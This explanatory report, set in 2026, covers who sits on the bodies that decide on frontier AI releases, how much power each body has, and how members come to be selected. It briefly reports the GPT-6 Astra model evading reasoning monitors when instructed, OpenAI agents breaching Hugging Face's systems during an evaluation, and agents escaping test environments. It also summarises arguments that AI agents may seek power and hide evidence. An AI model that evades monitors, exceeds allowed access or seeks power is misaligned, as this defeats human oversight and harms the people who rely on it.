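# Who sits on the bodies that decide whether powerful AI systems are deployed

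## The bodies and the power each one has

Each large developer of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, has to judge that a new model is safe enough before releasing it. This judgement usually involves staff who test the model, a committee of senior employees, executives, and sometimes the board of directors. Government institutes also test some models, and expert panels advise governments on the risks. A deployment body is any board, committee, panel or institute that decides, or formally advises on, whether an AI model is released or used.

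These bodies rarely have a mechanical rule to apply. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the written test for a dangerous model is whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company attaches no probability to that phrase. Two careful people could read the same test results and reach different answers, so a body's composition matters, meaning its members' mix of expertise, outside ties and views of risk. The way members come to serve may also make them systematically different from others who could have served, which is called a selection effect. For example, a company that fills a safety committee from its own senior staff draws on people who chose to join and stayed, and misses the critics who resigned. Members who work for the institution whose decision is at stake, as these employees do, are internal, and all others are external.

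### One release from start to finish: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after weeks of delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for the release decision. It addresses risks that could kill or severely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold.

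OpenAI's staff tested Astra first. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company warned on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of the evidence. In-house experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without any guidance. It had a working attack after 29 hours, though against a build that lacked some production protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, set the model 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI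 had to weigh this somewhat mixed evidence, and it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Outside experts had some influence on the thresholds, though they held no seat on any of the bodies. One biology test measures how well a model predicts the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Because it was hard to say what score should cause concern, OpenAI set a provisional threshold using an empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. A different group of experts might have led to a different threshold. Astra scored below the one OpenAI set.

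Under the framework, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It has no veto, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI says management may also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. One merit of the present arrangement is that an identifiable person answers for the outcome. But it also means that the group's composition affects a release only to the extent that the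 chief executive follows its advice.

Management's role in Astra's release is visible mainly in the results of its decisions. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on 28 August and by 1 September considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers instructed it to. The company released it anyway, citing tests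 in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model.

OpenAI wrote both September statements as "we" and named neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the executive who gave the final approval. Readers cannot tell from the statements whether the group was unanimous, divided or overruled.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Under the slightly different 2025 wording, the committee can review decisions and require reports, while the board can reverse a decision or order a new course. Neither text makes the committee's approval a condition of release, though OpenAI reported that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, a reasoning model from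 2024.

The process can also block a release. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told Parks that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization (*OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026).

### How OpenAI's rules moved during 2026

OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has a much lower bar for the harms it covers than the older Preparedness Framework, and includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. The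 board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for EU purposes. The company refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision, and its announcement describes that framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified matching safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, after Astra had neared the threshold. A rule written before anyone had seen such a model probably did need more detail. But the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and management decides on both releases and changes to the framework. The executives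 who must apply the rule can therefore rewrite it while a model is awaiting a decision, unless the board objects.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who supply the evidence, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In the autumn OpenAI moved its checks earlier in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that structured safety documentation should precede any further frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In November the company began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a model to pass one review before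 it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A committee that reviews a model only just before launch is now late, because employees may already have been working with it for weeks.

### Bodies that stop, appoint, test or advise

Other developers keep the power to stop a release within the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the review of dangerous capabilities to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month gave a leadership team the power to approve releases. xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, planned in its 2025 framework to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the scaling policy in force in 2025 left the decision to the chief executive and a designated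 Responsible Scaling Officer.

Governments have limited power over whether AI systems are deployed. The European Commission has the clearest power of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors but does not rule on models. The company designed it as a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a growing share of the board. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and the trustees to stay out of day-to-day business. The trustees might instead make sure that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate models for catastrophic risks and not simply to be first to market. The plan was for the trust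 to elect a majority of directors within four years, and Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public describes a trust with that power. The power is strong but slow to take effect. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, and if Anthropic's trustees disliked a decision of that kind, they could do little except change who makes the next one.

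Two government institutes test models and report what they find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Their governments set them up to work by agreement with developers and gave them no authority to forbid a release. OpenAI reached agreements with both in 2024, when each still had "AI Safety Institute" in its name. The institutes have technical skill and, where a company grants it, access to models before launch. The company decides whether to release a model, though a bad test result may embarrass it or persuade it to wait.

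Scientific panels are the bodies least directly involved in decisions about particular releases. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that appears to pose a concrete risk across the Union. The alert does not bind the Commission, but it may start the process that leads to a recall. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members summarise evidence for governments on the opportunities and risks of AI, but have no role in judging individual models.

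### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

In the United States, the main attempt to give companies a common structure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers in the two-page text. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company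 deals with the problems.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company undertakes |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and make public a plan with dates for its technical controls |
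| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and aim for a first compliance review by independent directors meeting as a committee |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The wording is weakest on the board committee, where the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a power to block a launch. The committee oversees, receives reports and sees that problems are fixed. The accord may change little at OpenAI, which already has a board committee and has begun admitting outside assessors. It could matter more at a company whose board has no such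 committee.

### The older committees used for comparison

The bodies that decide whether AI systems are deployed are new and work mostly in private, so much of the quantitative evidence on how members affect decisions comes from expert committees with a longer public record.

US drug advisory committees are panels of mostly outside experts whom the Food and Drug Administration convenes to discuss a product in public. Members vote on questions such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency makes the decision and need not follow the vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also makes recommendations for someone else to decide on, but its members are internal and it does not meet in public.

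Interest-rate committees set rates themselves. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has five internal and four external members, each with one vote. The Bank publishes how each member voted, which makes the committee the best place to see whether external members vote differently. The nearest AI equivalent is a company board with power over a release. However, the committee can change a rate by as little as a quarter of a point and correct it at a later meeting, while a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

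The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who should receive which vaccines. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the head of the Environmental Protection Agency on limits for common air pollutants. Both are useful comparisons because their members weigh technical evidence on a politically contested risk and the government appoints them, so a new administration can replace them. But these committees have decades of health data to work from, while nobody has comparable data on what a model with Astra's abilities does once millions of people can use it.

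Two differences limit all of these comparisons. AI bodies publish few votes, so researchers can seldom connect a member's background with that member's choice. AI bodies also rarely learn whether a decision was right. If each release of a certain kind carried a 2 percent chance of severe harm, ten releases in a row would still pass without such harm about 82 percent of the time. If the true chance were ten times lower, the figure would be about 98 percent. Ten safe launches therefore do very little to show which estimate was correct, and no one learns what a model would have done if the company holds it back. Smaller incidents provide some evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tested its production safeguards in retrospect and concluded that they would have prevented it. But a member of an AI safety committee who is wrong about a rare catastrophe could serve a whole term without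 any sign of it, whereas a central banker who misjudges inflation usually finds out within a couple of years.

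## Who the members are now

Four of the bodies have members, or at least leaders, whose names are public: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's board of directors, and the White House task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. Together they have 22 members, if nobody has left since the latest announcements. Most are business executives, investors or lawyers, and only three have worked mainly as AI researchers.

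The table lists one main field for each person, so it omits some second careers. The fourth column covers only AI work done as an employee of a company that trains frontier models, so a seat on the board does not count. A dash means that no such work or statement is known.

| Body and date | Member | Main expertise | AI work at a developer | Stated view of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
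| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee, September 2026 | Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning | – | Sees many serious risks; no number |
| | Paul Christiano | AI alignment | OpenAI, 2017–2021 | Loss of control: 4% over one year, 15% over three |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Technology executive | – | – |
| | Paul Nakasone | Military and cybersecurity | – | – |
| | Nicole Seligman (last named in 2024) | Law | – | – |
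| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2026 | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | – | – |
| | Richard Fontaine | National security policy | – | – |
| | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law | – | – |
| | Ben Bernanke | Economics | – | Sees an enormous range of outcomes; no number |
| Anthropic board, 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI research | OpenAI, then Anthropic | About 25% that AI goes very badly (2025) |
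| | Daniela Amodei | Company executive | OpenAI, then Anthropic | – |
| | Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital | – | – |
| | Jay Kreps | Software executive | – | – |
| | Reed Hastings | Technology executive | – | – |
| | Chris Liddell | Finance executive | – | – |
| | Vas Narasimhan | Medicine and pharmaceuticals | – | – |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Jay Clayton (chair) | Law | – | – |
| | Andrew Ferguson | Law | – | – |
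| | Emil Michael | Technology executive | – | – |
| | Scott Kupor | Venture capital | – | – |
| | JD Vance | Elected politics | – | Dismissive of "hand-wringing about safety" (2025) |
| | Scott Bessent | Finance | – | – |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Four directors led the committee when it began in May 2024, and none of them was an AI researcher. They were Bret Taylor, the software executive who chairs OpenAI's board; Sam Altman, the chief executive; D'Angelo; and Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also had seats, including AI researchers such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, and OpenAI (2024) presented his appointment as a response to the growing importance of cybersecurity. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. He studies how to make models robust,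 meaning hard to fool or break. OpenAI called him a "technical director" for its governance.

Taylor, Altman and the employees had left by September 2024, when Fortune (2024) listed Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. It is less clear whether all four are still there. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee still had four members in November 2025, but named only Kolter and Nakasone. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), written with AI assistance, mentions committee seats for Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone. It also profiles Seligman without mentioning a seat, though the omission may mean nothing. If all four stayed, the committee grew to five members when Christiano joined in September 2026.

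On that assumption, the committee had no AI researcher among its directors in May 2024, one among four that September and two among five two years later. Of the other three, D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and is the only director left from the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023, so he has seen a board confront management and lose. Nakasone led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Seligman was Sony's general counsel and handled the aftermath of the 2014 hack of its film studio. This is a strong group for judging a model like Astra, whose most worrying abilities were in cybersecurity. It has no biologist, although OpenAI's framework also covers biological weapons.

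Kolter has described his concerns without putting a probability on any of them. He told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. He also said that very few people, even in his own field, had anticipated the "explosion of risks" now emerging. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought Kolter's background suited the job, but his optimism depended partly on whether the committee could hire its own staff. That condition seems right, because a few part-time directors cannot repeat the company's tests and, without their own staff, would have to rely on OpenAI's employees for most of what they know.

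The two AI researchers have less formal power than their colleagues. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every foundation director at the time of the 2025 reorganisation would also sit on the company's board, except Kolter, who attends as a non-voting observer. A second director was to become an observer within a year, and Christiano, who joined as one, seems to fill that place. The arrangement keeps both researchers at some distance from the company's commercial decisions, but it also means that the people best able to question a technical claim can only speak at the company's board meetings, not vote.

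The wider foundation board shares the committee's power to delay a release. It had eight directors after the reorganisation. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. Counting Christiano, the board now has eleven directors if no one has left. Three of them, Vélez, Vince and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, made their careers in finance, and two are AI researchers. The board's one physician, the oncologist Sue Desmond-Hellmann, has not appeared on any published list of the safety committee's members.

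### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after OpenAI released Astra. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

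The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Companies often say such things about new directors, but this one had already put his views in writing.

On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it responded well. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

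The first part of Christiano's argument is about speed. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better systems produce more and better automated researchers, which then improve the systems. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If it is, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the network design that underlies current language models. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's estimate ranges from several months to several years.

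The second part is about what the systems would try to do. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. Christiano argues that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence, because those actions can also bring reward. Researchers had long treated this as a theoretical possibility, but he thinks recent incidents show that it is more than that. Rapid progress would make the problem worse by leaving less time to solve it and making failure more harmful. If companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and he writes that most people could then die.

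In a footnote he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described the figures as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, not the output of a model. They imply that he expects the danger to grow, because a steady risk of 4 percent a year would add up to only about 11.5 percent over three years. Reaching 15 percent would require a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years.

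He gave another figure in November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world faces "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of an AI takeover in the next year. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

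His estimate probably rose somewhat over those ten weeks, because Constantin reports that new evidence had affected his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. But the wording does not quite establish a rise from 4 to 10 percent. Proportionally, 4 percent is already closer to 10 than to 1, since 10 is two and a half times 4 and 4 is four times 1. The two statements also describe slightly different events, a loss of control in September and an AI takeover in November.

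In the same interview, Christiano said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because an adversary who has stolen their methods could overtake them if they later slow down for safety. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the weaknesses would take at least months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share this view.

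Christiano, a sitting member of OpenAI's safety committee, wants the company to halt a central part of its work. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's opinions. The only public hint of his colleagues' views is his remark in the September statement that he is encouraged by how seriously the other committee members take these issues, though they could do so and still think the risk is far lower than he does.

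### Anthropic's trust and board

Christiano had also been one of the five founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in poor countries; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US. Effective Ventures US supported projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously earlier than most. Anthropic said at the time that it had looked for people who deeply understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course.

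Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only founder left. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank, joined in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the departures of Bahl and Robinson. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who has served in three presidential administrations. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined later in 2026. The trust now has four trustees, though it was designed for five.

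The trust's membership has shifted from people who worked on AI risk or global poverty towards people who have run or advised public institutions. Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees reflect this change. In 2023 the company listed their backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Bernanke joined, it listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not AI safety. None of the four current trustees is an AI researcher. Cuéllar comes closest to the subject, having co-led a California working group on frontier models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

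The reasons given for the two 2026 appointments were also less about catastrophe. Shah said the trust needed people who understand AI's role in competition between nations, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said Bernanke would help the company anticipate the effects on workers and economies. Most AI companies lack this expertise. A former judge and a former central banker may also be better qualified than an alignment researcher to choose directors, which is the trust's main job. But Anthropic says the trustees also advise its leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving risk. On technical questions, they would now have to rely on someone else's reading of the evidence.

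Anthropic's board has seven directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose four of them: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's choices a majority. The other three directors are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which has invested in Anthropic.

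Dario Amodei is the only AI researcher among the seven. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go very badly with AI at about 25 percent. His figure isn't directly comparable with Christiano's because it has no deadline and covers more kinds of bad outcome. If the board wanted to question a release, the member who knew the most about the technical evidence would be the executive who had approved it. Narasimhan's experience is probably the most useful complement, because drug companies have to run large trials and satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product, and nobody else on the board has spent a career under rules like that.

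### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that its four leaders all hold other government posts. Jay Clayton is director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief of research, and Scott Kupor directs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. By December, Clayton was chair and the other three leaders were vice chairs. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the meeting with the companies that month.

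Their earlier careers were mostly in law, technology and finance. Clayton, a lawyer, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of the six has worked as an AI researcher.

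The group has no budget or legal authority, but it knows a good deal about how companies behave, and some of its members have powers of their own. Ferguson, for example, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. So one of the officials negotiating with these companies about voluntary safety measures can also demand documents from them.

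Of the six, Vance has made the clearest statement on catastrophic risk. In February 2025, he told a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He said this well before Astra, and before the administration signed a safety accord, so it may not reflect his current opinion.

The force also has an unusually broad list of groups to consult. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. None of the groups outside government has a seat, and the officials will decide whose views to seek and what to do with them.

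### The testing institutes and the scientific panels

Much of the technical expertise in government is in the testing institutes, and a good part of it came from the companies whose models they test. Christiano is the best-known example at the US institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was instead a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy.

The UK AI Security Institute has drawn on the same employers. In 2025 its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. People also move from the institute to AI companies. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. She describes this career in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe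 on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter the three wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

Some of the members are former colleagues. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, wrote a paper together on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Amodei now runs Anthropic, Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Irving went on to lead the UK institute's science. They understand one another's work and can talk frankly. But three apparently separate checks on a model may then share assumptions that their members learned at OpenAI, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between three groups with different training.

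Neither institute publishes a complete list of its staff with their former employers, so outsiders cannot calculate what share came from industry.

The European Union's AI Act sets a stricter rule for its scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This rules out the developers' current employees, who have the most recent experience of frontier models. The European Commission has capped the panel at 60 members, and the Act also calls for fair representation of countries and of men and women.

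The UN panel is the most varied of these bodies by design. At most two of its 40 members may come from the same country, and at most two may have the same employer, so at least 20 countries have a member. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has written about the harm that online disinformation does. None of the four bodies in the table has a member with a background similar to Ressa's.

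### Which kinds of expertise recur

Sorting the 22 people in the table by main field gives the following count.

| Main field | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Business, technology management, investment and finance | 9 | D'Angelo, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Michael, Kupor, Bessent |
| Law | 4 | Seligman, Cuéllar, Clayton, Ferguson |
| AI research | 3 | Kolter, Christiano, Dario Amodei |
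| National security | 2 | Nakasone, Fontaine |
| Health and medicine | 2 | Shah, Narasimhan |
| Economics | 1 | Bernanke |
| Elected politics | 1 | Vance |

Some of these labels are debatable. Clayton could count under national security because of his present job, and Kreps is an engineer as well as an executive. But under any reasonable labelling, people who have managed or financed companies outnumber AI researchers by about three to one.

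Two of the 22 members come from health, but both are at Anthropic and neither specialises in epidemics. Bernanke is the only clear representative of social science, and no member mainly studies how people use technology or how organisations fail. There are also no safety engineers, who in aviation and nuclear power work out how a complicated system could fail and what evidence would show that it is safe enough. Their absence is surprising because OpenAI is adopting safety cases, a method that those industries developed.

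None of the 22 holds a seat as a representative of people whom AI might harm. Drug advisory committees in the United States usually reserve a seat for a consumer representative, who votes alongside the scientists. This representative may not change many outcomes, but has the job of asking how a product will affect the people who use it.

The count also leaves out the people closest to the decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group but does not name its members. The three dismissed employees addressed their letter to this group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council, treating all three as responsible for overseeing safety. At Google DeepMind in 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI safety council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King led the responsibility and safety council, but the company has not published a full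 list of members for either. Meta's framework refers to a leadership team and xAI's to risk owners, both without names. Anthropic has been somewhat more open, and its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder.

These unnamed people are, almost by definition, company employees. In the table, only Dario and Daniela Amodei work for the company whose releases they help decide on. A full count would therefore include many more employees, and probably more AI researchers, since companies tend to fill such groups from their technical staff. The shortage of technical knowledge is probably real on the boards and the task force, but much smaller on the committees that see the test results first.

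## How people reach a seat, and why they leave it

Few AI researchers sit on the boards or the White House task force, and a list of members is not enough to tell why. Suitable candidates may be scarce, or the people who appoint members may not ask them. Candidates may also decline, or join and leave within a year, and each of these four explanations calls for a different remedy.

### Four steps to a seat

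Everyone who holds a seat has passed four steps. They belonged to the pool of people qualified to serve, an appointing authority nominated them, they accepted, and they stayed. An appointing authority is the person or group that can name, renew or remove members. If each step favours one kind of person slightly, the effects multiply:

*share of seats ∝ share of the pool × nomination rate × acceptance rate × staying rate*

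The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing a group's product by the total for all groups gives its share of the seats.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30 percent of qualified people are cautious, meaning they would approve a release only if they thought serious harm very unlikely. The table gives relative rates, so 0.5 against 1 means the appointing authority is half as likely to nominate a cautious candidate as one who is not.

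| Step | Cautious candidates | Everyone else | Cautious share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Nominated | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Accept | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12.5% |
| Stay | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10% |

The product is 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.063 for the cautious group and 0.70 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 for everyone else. Cautious members therefore hold 0.063 out of 0.630, or 10 percent of the seats. This can happen without anyone intending it, since executives may simply nominate people they have enjoyed working with, and the later gaps look small by themselves.

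The same formula can give the opposite result. Suppose the appointing authority nominates both groups at the same rate and both stay equally long, but cautious candidates accept at a rate of 0.9 and the others at 0.3. Cautious candidates might accept more often because they think the work is urgent, while the others see a part-time job with little reward. The products are 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the cautious hold 56 percent of the seats.

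The direction of selection therefore has to be settled with evidence, most of which is missing. Researchers would need to know whom a company considered, whom it asked and who refused, and AI companies do not publish this. Even with such records, researchers would struggle to separate nomination from acceptance, because an executive who expects a refusal may never ask. The formula also describes averages over many appointments. On a committee of five, one appointment fills a fifth of the seats, so chance and personal acquaintance can easily outweigh a general tendency.

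### A small pool

Industry employs most of the people who know frontier models well. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Independence rules shrink the pool further. The EU's scientific panel cannot take a developer's current employees, and Anthropic's trustees may have no financial stake in Anthropic, which excludes former employees who want to keep their shares. The remaining candidates are mostly academics, nonprofit researchers and government testers.

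With so few candidates, the same people turn up repeatedly. The clearest case is Paul Christiano, who held posts at two rival developers and in two governments in about three years. In September 2023, while he was one of Anthropic's trustees, the British government put him on the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. He left the trust in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the institute's US counterpart, and then joined OpenAI's safety committee.

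Yoshua Bengio has also served on bodies at more than one institution. He was on the same British advisory board and now sits on the UN panel. The number of such people rises to four if we count the US Department of Homeland Security's short-lived AI Safety and Security Board, whose members in 2024 included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The true numbers may be higher, because most committees inside companies do not publish their membership.

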